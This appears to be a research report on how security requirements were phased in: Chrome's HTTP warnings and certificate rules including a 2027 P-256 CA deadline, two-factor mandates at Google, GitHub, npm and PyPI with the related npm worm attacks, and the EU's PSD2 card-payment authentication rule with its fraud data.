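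Google introduced the prompt as an optional setting in 2022. Following a schedule that Thompson and colleagues published a year ahead, Chrome turned it on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who use Enhanced Safe Browsing, and in October for everyone else. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain that the label was no longer enough because people overlook passive warnings, and because it appears only after the insecure connection has happened and never appears on addresses that redirect immediately. They add that while HTTP was still common, the label was the strongest warning a browser could give without spoiling people's use of the web.

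Before the launch, the Chrome team switched the prompt on for a small percentage of Chrome 141 users to test how often people would see it. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. By then public HTTP was down to about 3% of visits or less, depending on the system, close to the 1% that Monica Chew of Mozilla had wanted Chrome to wait for.

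The trial is good evidence that the prompt doesn't bother people much. It can't show whether the prompt moves websites to HTTPS, since site owners have little reason to react to a warning that few visitors see. Even now that everyone sees the prompt, its effect will be hard to see in the overall figures. Public sites are already at 97–99%, so the prompt can add three points at most. Google also expected the companies it had contacted to switch before October, so part of the effect should have come before the prompt appeared.

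For the small sites whose owners had objected to the label, the harm depends on whether readers return. Chrome soon stops showing the prompt to a blog's regular visitors, but it shows the prompt to almost everyone who visits an old archive that people reach once through a search engine.

### Shorter certificate lifetimes

Sites that already had HTTPS also faced tighter rules. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of CAs and browser makers, sets the maximum lifetime of a certificate. In 2017 the CAs resisted a cap of about 12 months and settled on 825 days. A second proposal for a cap of about a year failed in 2019. The limit fell to 398 days in 2020, after Apple announced that its devices would reject new certificates that lasted longer.

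In April 2025 the Forum voted on Apple's proposal for a much tighter schedule. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 CAs voted in favour, none against, and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favour. The table gives the schedule, as the security blogger Scott Helme set it out, and the number of renewals a year that each limit implies.

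| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days | 0.9 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 |

Under the last rule, someone who takes an hour to install a certificate by hand would spend about a working day a year on each one. Software can renew certificates with no human effort through ACME, the protocol behind Let's Encrypt, and this was routine by 2025. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, reported that Let's Encrypt served 762 million websites, up from 492 million a year earlier, and issued ten million certificates on some days.

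The ballot's sponsors gave several reasons for the change. A certificate records facts that were true when the CA issued it, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the domain has changed hands or that someone else has obtained the key. Browsers can't rely on revocation to deal with such cases, because the systems that publish revocations are slow, overloaded or out of date. Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage when a CA makes a mistake. Finally, a weakness could be found in a cryptographic method at any time, and the web would then need to replace its certificates quickly.

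The sponsors also pointed out that CAs already had to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances. Every site owner should therefore have been able to replace a certificate within a day, but many couldn't.

Four of the five CAs that abstained explained why, mostly out of concern for customers who might not be able to automate. JPRS, a Japanese CA, doubted that everyone could keep to the timetable. SECOM, also Japanese, expected some customers to face costs and saw no clear case for choosing 47 days over 90. Helme replied that renewing by hand is already impractical at 90 days.

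IdenTrust, which had helped Let's Encrypt get started, objected on narrower grounds. It supported automation for ordinary certificates, which show only that someone controls a domain, but it wasn't convinced that shorter lifetimes would improve the security of certificates that also show an organisation's identity. Helme took this as a sign that such certificates involve too much manual work. The ballot still allows for that work, however. A CA will have to repeat its check of the domain every 10 days, but it can reuse its check of the organisation for 398 days. A person might therefore vet a company about once a year while software handles the renewals.

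TWCA, a CA in Taiwan, warned that sites that failed to automate might go back to HTTP. An expired certificate triggers a full-page warning, while an HTTP site then got only a mark in the corner. Helme dismissed the idea, but sites did have this incentive when TWCA described it. The October prompt has since weakened it, because new visitors to a site that drops HTTPS now see a warning too.

The vote fits the theory that easier adoption makes strict rules possible. CAs resisted a one-year limit in 2017 but accepted a 47-day limit in 2025, after automation had spread. But Apple had shown in 2020 that a browser maker could impose a limit without winning a vote, so some CAs may have seen little point in opposing this one. Helme also argues partly the reverse, that site owners had been slow to automate because nobody required it, and that the new limits, with four years to prepare, would push them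 to adopt the automation that makes those limits manageable.

### 102 days to replace a quarter of certificates

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but didn't name the methods. The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) set a deadline of 15 March 2027 for P-256, a common type of signing key.

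The rule covers CAs' keys. A CA's root certificate, which comes with the browser, signs an intermediate certificate, which signs the website's certificate. From the deadline, Chrome will show a full-page warning if the root or any intermediate has a P-256 key, whatever the date of the site's certificate. A site may keep a P-256 key for now, though Google advises against it. Starting with the CAs makes sense because anyone who worked out a CA's key could forge a certificate for any website, whereas a stolen site key exposes only that site.

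Google didn't explain why it had singled out P-256. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that someone had broken P-256, though he didn't know the details. To cryptographers, "broken" means weaker than the designers intended. The cryptographer Adam Back replied that the NSA's approved list has left out P-256 since 2015, so Google may be following old guidance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no immediate threat, but *Chrome sperrt ab März Zertifikate mit P-256-CA* (KIberblick, 2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that at least one widely used method may be "within reach of well-resourced state actors".

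Three months is a short time to change the certificates of so much of the web. By Google's count, about a quarter of valid certificates depend on a P-256 CA. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) independently puts the share at about 23%, using public certificate logs.

The deadline is feasible partly because so few organisations have to act. Hurst, who founded Google's own CA, Google Trust Services, found 340 affected CA certificates belonging to eight companies. Google Trust Services accounts for 15.2 of the 23 points, Sectigo for 5.8 and SSL.com for 2.0, and the other five together account for less than 0.1. Google is now asking only a few CAs to issue from different keys, whereas its label in 2018 put pressure on the owners of millions of sites.

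Automatic renewal handles much of the remaining work. KIberblick reports that over 99% of the affected certificates will expire before the deadline anyway, so most sites can change CA keys at a routine renewal. Hurst expects that most owners won't notice. The lifetime limits alone wouldn't have produced such a high figure. If every site used the longest lifetime allowed and renewals were spread evenly, 12% of certificates would expire within 102 days under the 825-day limit, 26% under the 398-day limit and 51% under the present 200-day limit. The actual figure is higher because the CAs concerned mostly issue certificates with much shorter lifetimes than the rules permit.

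With automated renewal, the adoption threshold depends on the share of certificates that comply on the day of enforcement, which may be far higher than the share on the day of the announcement. About 75% complied when the rule was announced, roughly the HTTPS share in Firefox when Chrome labelled all HTTP pages in July 2018. The new penalty is much harsher, since a full-page warning stops most people and a small label doesn't. Google can threaten it because it expects nearly everyone to comply by the time the penalty starts.

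Chrome can act even faster. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that eight intermediate keys at eMudhra, an Indian CA, were so poorly generated that anyone could easily recover them. *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (Chrome Root Program, 2026) states that Chrome immediately blocked the keys that sites were using. That danger was certain and the problem lay with one company, whereas the danger to P-256 is uncertain, at least from what is publicly known, and an immediate block would have put a warning on sites across the web.

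### Who may be caught out

KIberblick considers three months very tight for changing certificates, and the change could go wrong in several ways. For example, a certificate installed by hand in December 2026 may last until late June 2027, but Chrome will reject it from March if it depends on a P-256 CA. Such certificates were rare when Google made its announcement, making up under 1% of the affected quarter of certificates and less than 0.25% of the total.

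Automation brings a different risk, because the software may renew a certificate under the same CA key as before. This depends on whether the CA has other keys ready. SSL.com has 48 intermediates with larger elliptic-curve keys and only four with P-256. Google Trust Services has nine with P-256 and none with a larger curve. Google Trust Services now recommends certificates that use RSA, an older type of key, and has made them its default, according to Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026). Hurst says the company originally chose P-256 because its signatures are smaller, which saves data on every connection. Sites that move will probably lose some speed. The work also falls in December, when many companies freeze changes to their systems.

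Many site owners never chose a CA, because a hosting company or content delivery network (a service that carries a site's traffic) chose one for them. Google has written to the affected CAs but hasn't published a list, so an owner has to inspect the site's certificates with a short command or ask the host. On 4 December, Cyber Security News Report found that signal.org depended on a P-256 CA. It also found that Hacker News, a technology forum, would pass the test despite having a P-256 key of its own, because its CA, Let's Encrypt, uses larger keys. In *Chrome P-256 Certificate Warning*, Kade (2026) checked 64 big sites and found eight affected, including Gmail.

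Some apps could break before the deadline. Developers sometimes "pin" an app to one intermediate certificate, so that it won't connect through any other. When the server moves to a new CA key, a pinned app stops working until its developer updates it and users install the new version. A change that takes a CA a few days can depend on how quickly thousands of people install an update.

Other browser makers are moving at different speeds. Microsoft will stop trusting P-256 root certificates in Windows from 23 February 2027, three weeks before Chrome's deadline, and in its Edge browser from 15 March. KIberblick notes that Mozilla has set no date and wants to talk to the CAs first, although AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reported that Mozilla was dropping the standard too.

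Google sees the change as a stopgap. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that the company aims to finish its own move to post-quantum cryptography by 2029, when the 47-day limit takes effect. Google has warned that more changes may follow before then, possibly with even less notice.

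## Two-factor authentication on GitHub, npm and consumer accounts

Hosting companies could turn on HTTPS without site owners doing anything. Two-factor authentication (2FA) is harder to handle on users' behalf, because they have to keep providing a second proof of identity for as long as the account exists. The benefit also sometimes goes to other people, since attackers who take over the account of someone who publishes popular software can run malicious code on the computers of everyone who installs it.

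### What each form costs and what it stops

Most services offer some of these four forms.

| Form | What the user has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text message | Register a phone number and type in the code that arrives | Attackers can hijack the number or trick the user into giving up the code |
| Code app | Install a free app, link it to the account once and copy a fresh code at login | Attackers can trick the user into giving up the code |
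| Security key | Buy a small device, preferably two, and plug it in and tap it | The user may lose it |
| Passkey | Unlock a phone or computer with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN | The user needs a suitable device and may lose it |

Phishing defeats both kinds of code in the same way. The attacker sets up a copy of the login page, collects the victim's password and code, and enters them on the real site before the code expires. Text messages are also open to SIM hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of the victim's phone number and receives the codes directly. Security keys and passkeys avoid both problems. They use a standard called WebAuthn, in which the browser ties each response to the address of the site that requested it, so a response given to a fake site doesn't work on the real one. X's *Account Security* therefore ranks security keys as the strongest method, code apps second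 and text messages last.

Codes sent by text message still stop most attacks. Google's *New research* (2019) describes a year-long study with two American universities in which these codes blocked every automated bot, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. A prompt tapped on a phone blocked 100%, 99% and 90%. Nobody who used only security keys fell for targeted phishing. These figures cover the extra checks that Google makes at suspicious logins, not 2FA at every login, but the protection is similar. Google estimated that only about one user in a million faced the hackers for hire behind the targeted attacks, so text codes remove most of the danger for almost everyone.

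The biggest drawback of two-factor authentication may be the risk of losing the account. In an experiment, 38% of Google users didn't have their phone with them when Google asked for it, and 34% couldn't remember their secondary email address. Google gave this risk as its reason for not demanding a second proof of identity at every login.

### How few people chose it

European rules require two-factor authentication (2FA) for many card payments, but for most online accounts it was long optional. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, had offered it since 2013, according to Dark Reading. *Software security starts with the developer* (GitHub, 2022) reports that only 16.5% of GitHub's active users had turned it on by May 2022. The share was 6.44% at npm, the GitHub-run registry from which JavaScript developers download shared packages of code.

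Adoption was lower on consumer services. In January 2018 the Google engineer Grzegorz Milka said that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used 2FA (The Washington Times, 2018). On Twitter the share was 2.3% in the second half of 2020, and 80% of those users relied on text messages, according to SecurityWeek. A year later, Twitter's 2FA share had risen to 2.6%.

Milka said Google hadn't made 2FA mandatory because of usability: "How many people would we drive out of using Google accounts". But a code app is free and takes a few minutes to set up, and Duo's *Two-Step Verification or Two Factor* cites research by Google and the University of California in which only 3.1% of users turned on 2FA even after recovering a hijacked Gmail account.

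Some of those users may have just been locked out and feared it would happen again. Habit probably matters too. Participants in the bank-account experiment by Redmiles and colleagues were shown the risk and reward as numbers, but Gmail users see neither figure, and nothing happens if they leave the setting alone.

### Google changes the default

Google dealt with this by making the choice for people. In October 2021 it announced that it would enrol another 150 million users in 2FA by the end of the year and require two million YouTube creators to turn it on (Mardini and Kim, 2021, *Making sign-in safer and more convenient*). It enrolled only accounts that already had backup methods, so that their owners could switch easily. The second step was usually tapping a prompt on a phone.

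By February 2022 Google had enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification (2SV). *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported a 50% fall in hijacked accounts among them.

It's less clear what Google compared the enrolled accounts with. Kim's wording suggests it compared the same accounts before and after enrollment, while SC Magazine says enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones. The second comparison would overstate the benefit of 2FA, since people who have set up a recovery phone are probably more careful in general. But Google was already challenging suspicious logins before it enrolled anyone, so the 50% may understate what 2FA does for an account with no such protection.

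Google reached more people in a few months by turning on two-factor authentication by default than it had in years of encouraging them to use it. The benefit to each user hadn't changed, but Google had removed the set-up and started with the people who would find the extra login step easiest.

For other users, Google reserved the extra step for risky logins. According to Google's *The past, present and future of authentication*, more than 70% of regularly used accounts get a second check when a login looks suspicious. Google has made 2FA compulsory where a hijacking could do more damage, as with YouTube channels and Google Cloud, which began requiring it for personal accounts in May 2025.

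### GitHub's mandate

In 2021 attackers took over the npm accounts of several package maintainers, who can release new versions of a package, and put malicious code into popular packages such as ua-parser-js, coa and rc. According to GitHub (2021), some of the accounts hijacked in attacks like these had no 2FA. GitHub responded by requiring 2FA for maintainers of the most important packages.

GitHub first required 2FA for maintainers of the 100 most popular npm packages in February 2022, then for the top 500 in May. It later extended the rule to every package with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents (other packages that rely on it). By May, about 88% of the top 100's maintainers had 2FA, according to Tech Newsday's *GitHub Issues Compulsory 2FA Transition For Developers* (2022). Before enrolling the last group, GitHub promised in *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account*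 (2022) to simplify logging in with WebAuthn and to improve account recovery.

In May 2022 GitHub announced that everyone who contributed code on its main site would need 2FA by the end of 2023. It then spent ten months preparing. Mike Hanley, its security chief, told IT Brew that his team had interviewed people from corporate customers to open-source volunteers and asked for their views on the designs (*GitHub convinced 95% of code contributors to opt into 2FA*).

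GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* lists the changes, most of which dealt with lockouts. Users could now register both an authenticator app and a phone number and choose which one GitHub would ask for first. Anyone permanently locked out could detach their email address from the old account and use it to open a new one.

GitHub began the rollout on 13 March 2023 with small groups, chosen by how much damage a hijacked account could do. They included people who had published apps or packages, administrators of organisations, and contributors to roughly the top four million code repositories. After each group, GitHub set the size and date of the next based on how many people had enrolled, locked themselves out or asked for help.

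GitHub gave each person about 45 days' notice by email and through banners on the site. After the deadline, it asked them to enable 2FA on their first visit each day. They could put this off for a week, which began only when they first signed in after the deadline, so people who had been away didn't return to a blocked account. After that week they couldn't use GitHub until they had enrolled. Twenty-eight days after enrolling, they had to use their second factor once as a test, and anyone who failed could reset it while still logged in.

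### Compulsion and redesign

GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* reports that, by early 2024, nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had enrolled, and 2FA adoption among all active contributors had risen by 54%.

GitHub calls the 95% an "opt-in rate", but the alternative was losing access, and the requirement must explain most of it. The improved sign-up process was open to every user, so if better design had been enough, contributors without a deadline would have enrolled at a similar rate.

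The 54% increase suggests that active contributors as a whole did not reach 95%. Because the increase is relative, they would have had to start at about 62% to reach it. The last published share for active users was 16.5%, and a 54% increase from there would reach only about 25%. Contributors probably started higher than users in general. The people in the required groups were more involved than most, so some of them would have enrolled without the requirement, but it's hard to believe that nearly all of them would have.

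The effect of the redesign is easier to see in what happened after people enrolled. Hanley's team had expected to need more support staff, but support requests about 2FA fell by a third, and account recovery requests that took a lot of staff time fell by 54%. GitHub says the 28-day test helped 25% of users repair their settings. Users became 47% more likely to set up two or more methods, the share relying on text messages dropped by almost a quarter, and people registered nearly 1.4 million passkeys in the months after July 2023. GitHub never ran the mandate with the old process, so it can't say how many lockouts the changes prevented.

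The redesign also made the mandate manageable for GitHub by reducing the work of helping locked-out users. GitHub set the pace of the rollout partly by how much support work it could handle.

GitHub announced its mandate when 16.5% of users had enrolled, far below the roughly 75% adoption at which Chrome labelled all HTTP pages. One reason GitHub could act earlier is that it put pressure on the people who could fix the problem in minutes, while Chrome's warnings reached visitors, who could do nothing about them. Developers also can't leave GitHub as easily as people can change browsers, since their projects and collaborators are there. And GitHub applied the mandate group by group, so it never faced all the holdouts at once.

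Hanley told IT Brew that it was too early to claim that the mandate had reduced breaches. Some developers were still hard to enroll because they had no phone or couldn't control the software on their computer.

### Why automated publishing escaped the rule

Two-factor authentication requires a person to be present. Many npm projects publish automatically, using a build service such as GitHub Actions to test, package and upload the code, so nobody is there to tap a key. These projects used an access token instead, a secret string that the build service stores and uses in place of a login. Anyone who steals the token can publish in the maintainer's name, however strong the maintainer's 2FA is.

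On 14 September 2025 GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) that had entered npm through hijacked maintainer accounts. The worm added a script to popular packages that ran when someone installed them. It could steal npm tokens and other secrets from that person's machine and use them to infect more packages. GitHub removed over 500 packages, according to its post *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*.

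A replacement for stored tokens already existed. PyPI, the registry for Python packages, had introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm had added it in July 2025. Braden (2026), in *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM*, proposes the same for the Swift programming language and describes how it works. In outline:

1. On the registry, the maintainer names the code repository and the workflow (the script that runs the automated job) that may publish the package.
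2. When the workflow runs, the build service gives the job a signed identity token stating which repository and workflow it belongs to. These tokens follow a standard called OpenID Connect, or OIDC.
3. The job presents the identity token to the registry.
4. The registry checks the signature and compares the token's statements with the maintainer's settings.
5. If they match, the job can publish that package with a credential that soon expires.

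The maintainer sets this up once and has no secret to store, renew or leak. As with ACME for certificates, the software authenticates without human involvement.

### Penalties on npm

GitHub had planned to let trusted publishing spread on its own. Within about two months it dropped that plan, saying attackers weren't waiting, and began to close off stored tokens instead. "Classic" tokens gave broad access to an account, while newer "granular" ones can be limited to certain packages and permissions. The table shows what happened to the tokens that could still publish with nobody present.

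| Date | What GitHub changed | Stored tokens that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | New granular tokens that can publish expire after 7 days by default and 90 at most | Classic tokens and older granular tokens |
| 5 November 2025 | Nobody can create classic tokens; granular tokens that can publish require 2FA unless the maintainer ticks a "Bypass 2FA" box | Existing classic tokens and bypass tokens |
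| 9 December 2025 | All classic tokens stop working | Bypass tokens |
| 19 May 2026 | All existing bypass tokens that can publish stop working | New bypass tokens |
| 31 July 2026 | Bypass tokens can no longer change maintainers, access rights or other tokens | Bypass tokens, for publishing |
| January 2027 (target) | Bypass tokens can no longer publish directly | None |

GitHub softened the early steps. Its September plan limited granular tokens to seven days, but GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) made seven days the default and 90 days the maximum. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) set 19 November as the end date for classic tokens, but GitHub revoked them almost three weeks later. That day, it also temporarily restored an old login route because removing it had broken older versions of Yarn, a popular tool for installing packages, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens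 revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

Even so, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warned that the change might break release systems that followed GitHub's earlier documentation. Socket, a security company, called it one of the most disruptive npm changes in recent memory.

Trusted publishing couldn't yet replace every token. It worked with only two build services, GitHub Actions and GitLab, and npm was still developing a way to set it up for many packages at once. Maintainers who had switched still needed a token to change labels such as "latest", which tell npm which version to install. GitHub closed that gap on 30 September 2026 (*Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing*, 2026). The bypass box therefore made publishing easier for maintainers who still needed tokens, but it also gave attackers a way in.

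In May 2026 a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud reached npm packages related to AntV, a set of tools for drawing charts. VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* cites two counts. Socket found 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, published in about an hour, and another security firm, SafeDep, found 637 versions of 317 packages, published in 22 minutes. On 19 May npm cancelled every granular token that could publish without 2FA. Some automated releases failed until their maintainers created new tokens, which npm still allowed to bypass 2FA.

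The same month, npm introduced staged publishing, which made a ban feasible. A build service uploads a new version to a queue, and a maintainer approves it with 2FA before anyone can install it (The Hacker News, *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks*, 2026). The upload can stay automatic because the maintainer's approval comes later.

Two months later, GitHub set out its plan to phase out bypass tokens in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The first restriction took effect on 31 July, and *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) confirmed January as the target for the second. Once that takes effect, bypass tokens will be able to read private packages and queue new versions, but not release them.

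Since December 2025, GitHub has also switched on 2FA by default in the settings of each new package. Version 12 of the npm program, released in July 2026, no longer runs a package's installation scripts unless the user allows them. This closes the route that both worms used and protects people who install packages even when a maintainer has been careless.

GitHub says that in autumn 2025 it stopped letting npm users set up code apps for 2FA, in favour of security keys and passkeys, and planned to phase out code apps already in use. Security keys and passkeys block phishing better, but the change takes away the one form of 2FA that needs no particular hardware and costs nothing.

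### Attacks on trusted publishing

Trusted publishing protects against the theft of stored tokens, but not against an attacker who gets inside the build. In the attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript tools, the intruders abused its GitHub Actions set-up and copied an identity token from the memory of the machine running the release, according to a report by the security firm Snyk, cited by VPNCentral. The malicious versions then came out through the project's legitimate release process.

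In September 2026 the security firm CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised npm package with valid provenance, the record of where and how a package was built (Mascellino 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*). If an attacker controls the place where the build happens, the record can be accurate even though the package is malicious.

Trusted publishing settings can also be a weak point. A flaw in npm's version exposed more than 1,500 packages (Adebayo, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, October 2026). A new npm configuration now expires if nobody successfully publishes with it within 48 hours (Smith, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*, October 2026). GitHub recommends combining trusted publishing with staged publishing, so that an intruder in the build would also need a maintainer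 to approve the release.

### PyPI's free keys and the maintainers who objected

PyPI, which has a handful of volunteers and a small paid staff, took a gentler approach. It began offering 2FA in 2019 with help from a grant. In July 2022 it announced that maintainers of "critical" projects, the top 1% by downloads, would have to use 2FA, and offered them free security keys paid for by Google. Vumetric's *PyPI mandates 2FA for critical projects, developer pushes back* (2022) reported 8,218 critical accounts and over 28,000 PyPI users who had already turned on 2FA by choice.

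PyPI had 4,000 free security keys to give away. It gave each maintainer two, in case one got lost, so the keys could cover 2,000 people, or about a quarter of the accounts maintaining critical packages. It could send them to only 11 countries, and only to people who hadn't yet turned on 2FA. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, thought there were enough for every maintainer of a critical package, which could be true only if about three quarters of them already had 2FA or lived outside those countries. Maintainers who didn't get a key could use a free code app, so nobody had to buy a key to comply.

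The offer also annoyed some early adopters. In the forum thread *Fishing attempt ("[PyPi] Package Validation")*, a maintainer who was a "broke student" complained that it rewarded those who hadn't bothered and left out those who had paid for their own keys.

Other maintainers objected to the rule itself. Markus Unterwaditzer, who wrote the package atomicwrites, deleted it from PyPI and uploaded it again to get rid of the "critical" label. This broke software that relied on older versions, which PyPI later restored, according to Talk Python. Some developers moved their code elsewhere.

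OpenSSF supported the mandate but thought the complaint behind these protests was reasonable. Maintainers give their code away, usually with no guarantee and no pay, and they could see each new duty as part of a guarantee they had never agreed to. Free security keys don't address that complaint, just as free certificates didn't address Dave Winer's objection to Google's power over the web.

In May 2023, Donald Stufft, a PyPI administrator, announced that PyPI was extending the rule to everyone who maintains a project (PyPI, 2023). He argued that the rule also helps individual developers, who have to check the packages they use and clean up after an attack alone, while a company can hire people to do both. A single compromised package is also enough to infect a computer, even if few people download it.

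Stufft's explanation of the timing bears on whether adoption has to become easier before a mandate. In July 2022 PyPI had no plans to go beyond the top 1%, because it was worried about the burden on maintainers and its own volunteers. Since then, trusted publishing had made it easier to release packages under 2FA, and GitHub's mandate meant that many maintainers already had 2FA or soon would. PyPI had also gained confidence in its own system and found the money for a security engineer. Account hijackings created emergencies that took up volunteers' time, so not acting was a burden too.

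This is one administrator's account, but it fits the order of events. One platform's mandate can also make another's easier to meet, because a developer who has installed a code app for GitHub needs only a few minutes to add PyPI.

PyPI also waited when it found a problem. In February 2022 it began warning people with 2FA that they could no longer upload packages with just a password, and it planned to enforce the rule after six months. But some users raised concerns about the tokens they would need to create new projects, and the rule took effect only in June 2023 (PyPI, 2023). From 1 January 2024, every account needed 2FA before its owner could upload files or manage a project (Fiedler, 2024, *2FA Required for PyPI*). People who only download packages don't need an account, so the rule didn't affect them.

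PyPI therefore offered trusted publishing eight months before its general 2FA mandate, whereas npm first required 2FA of some maintainers more than three years before it offered trusted publishing. But PyPI still let maintainers create stored tokens after its mandate took effect. The 2026 worm campaign reached PyPI packages too, although most of the activity Socket tracked was on npm.

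## European card payments: a two-factor rule that came before the tools were ready

PyPI had trusted publishing in place before it required 2FA of every maintainer. For card payments, the European Union set a legal deadline for two-factor authentication first, and many banks and online shops couldn't comply when it arrived.

### What the rule requires

The rule comes from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015). Banks and other payment companies must apply "strong customer authentication" when customers access their accounts online, make an electronic payment or do anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud.

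The customer has to supply two proofs of different kinds, out of something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the detailed requirements but doesn't prescribe a technology. For online payments, the code generated from the two proofs works only for one amount and one payee, so a thief who steals the code for a €20 book can't use it to send €2,000 elsewhere.

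The rule allows many exceptions. An online payment of up to €30 can skip the check if the customer has spent no more than €100, or made no more than five payments, since the last check. The limit for contactless payments in shops is €50, with a running total of €150 or five payments. Payments at parking machines, transport fares, repeat payments of the same amount to the same company and payments to payees on a customer's trusted list are also exempt.

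The exemption for low-risk payments lets payment companies that keep fraud low put their customers through fewer checks. A company may skip two-factor checks on low-risk online card payments of up to €100 if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%, up to €250 at 0.06% and up to €500 at 0.01%. If its rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, it loses the exemption for that band.

### Three dates for Europe and Britain

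The regulation applied from 14 September 2019, eighteen months after its publication. In June 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which had drafted it, told national regulators that they could delay enforcing it. In October the EBA set 31 December 2020 as the end of the delay. The rule remained law throughout, and payment companies had to report their progress on a fixed set of measures.

Britain took longer. According to Computer Weekly, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) first moved its deadline to March 2021, citing the rule's complexity, "a lack of preparedness" and the possible effect on consumers. It then added six months because of Covid. The FCA's *Deadline extension for Strong Customer Authentication* moved the deadline to 14 March 2022, two and a half years after the original date, because the industry faced "ongoing challenges" in getting ready.

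Some EU regulators also had doubts about the deadline. Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2021* says that in early 2021 several considered phasing the rule in, starting with large payments and then extending it to smaller ones.

### How ready the industry was

The EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021) tracked online card payments through the delay. The table gives the median across countries.

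| | June 2020 | Sept 2020 | Dec 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards set up for strong authentication | 62% | 64% | 91% | 98% |
| Customers enrolled | 61% | 53% | 76% | 89% |
| Online shops able to support it | 70% | 74% | 91% | 96% |
| Payments where the bank asked for it | 10% | 13% | 16% | 28% |
| Payments that broke the rule | 73% | 63% | 60% | 11% |

Banks and shops did much of their preparation in the last three months before the deadline. The share of cards that were ready rose by 2 percentage points over the summer of 2020 and by 27 in the autumn. The deadline is the most likely cause, since the technology can't have become that much easier in one autumn. The data are rough, though. For example, the number of enrolled customers fell over the summer, probably because of a change in reporting, since people had little reason to un-enrol.

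A payment can go through the two-factor check only if the card, the customer and the shop are all ready. If the three kinds of readiness were unrelated, about 26% of payments could have done so in June 2020, 63% in December and 84% in April 2021. The true shares were probably higher, because the EBA understood that many unenrolled customers hadn't bought anything online for a year.

Yet 60% of payments still broke the rule in the last quarter of 2020. Some of the gap arises because that figure covers three months, while the readiness figures describe the end of December. The rest suggests that many companies could have complied earlier but waited until they had to.

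Most customers didn't face a check after the rule took effect. From the last quarter of 2020 to April 2021, the median share of payments with a check rose by 12 percentage points, while the share that banks let through under an exemption rose by 25 points, from 6% to 31%. Companies complied more by classifying payments as exempt than by checking customers, although the EBA warned that some had reported their exemptions inaccurately.

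### The effect on fraud

Over the same period, card issuers' fraud losses fell from 0.12% of the value of online card payments in June 2020 to 0.09% in December and 0.06% in April 2021. The EBA says only that stronger authentication "may have" caused the fall. Its caution is justified, because the fraud rate was already a quarter lower in December, when banks were checking just 16% of payments. Either banks were checking the riskiest payments or something else was also reducing fraud.

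A second line of evidence is that payments without the check had more fraud than payments with it. EBA (2022) reported that online card payments without strong authentication had five times as much fraud by number, and three times as much by value, as those with it. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the EBA and the European Central Bank, covers all electronic card payments, including those in shops. In 2024, fraud rates were twice as high without the check as with it when the shop's payment company was inside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). When the company was outside, where the rule may not apply, they were three times as high by value and four times by number.

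These ratios could be wrong in either direction. Exemptions are meant for safe payments, and contactless purchases in shops make up most of the unchecked ones, so a like-for-like comparison might show a wider gap. But some of the fraud on unchecked payments may have moved there because criminals avoid the check. A before-and-after comparison avoids the first problem. In France the fraud rate for online card payments fell by 30% between 2019 and 2022, according to the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Recommandations sur le remboursement des victimes de fraude* (2023). The Banque de France's *Rapport 2025 de l'OSMP* (2026) puts the rate for all card payments in 2025 at a historic low of €47 per €100,000. Together with the other evidence, these figures suggest that the rule probably cut card fraud, but they don't show by how much.

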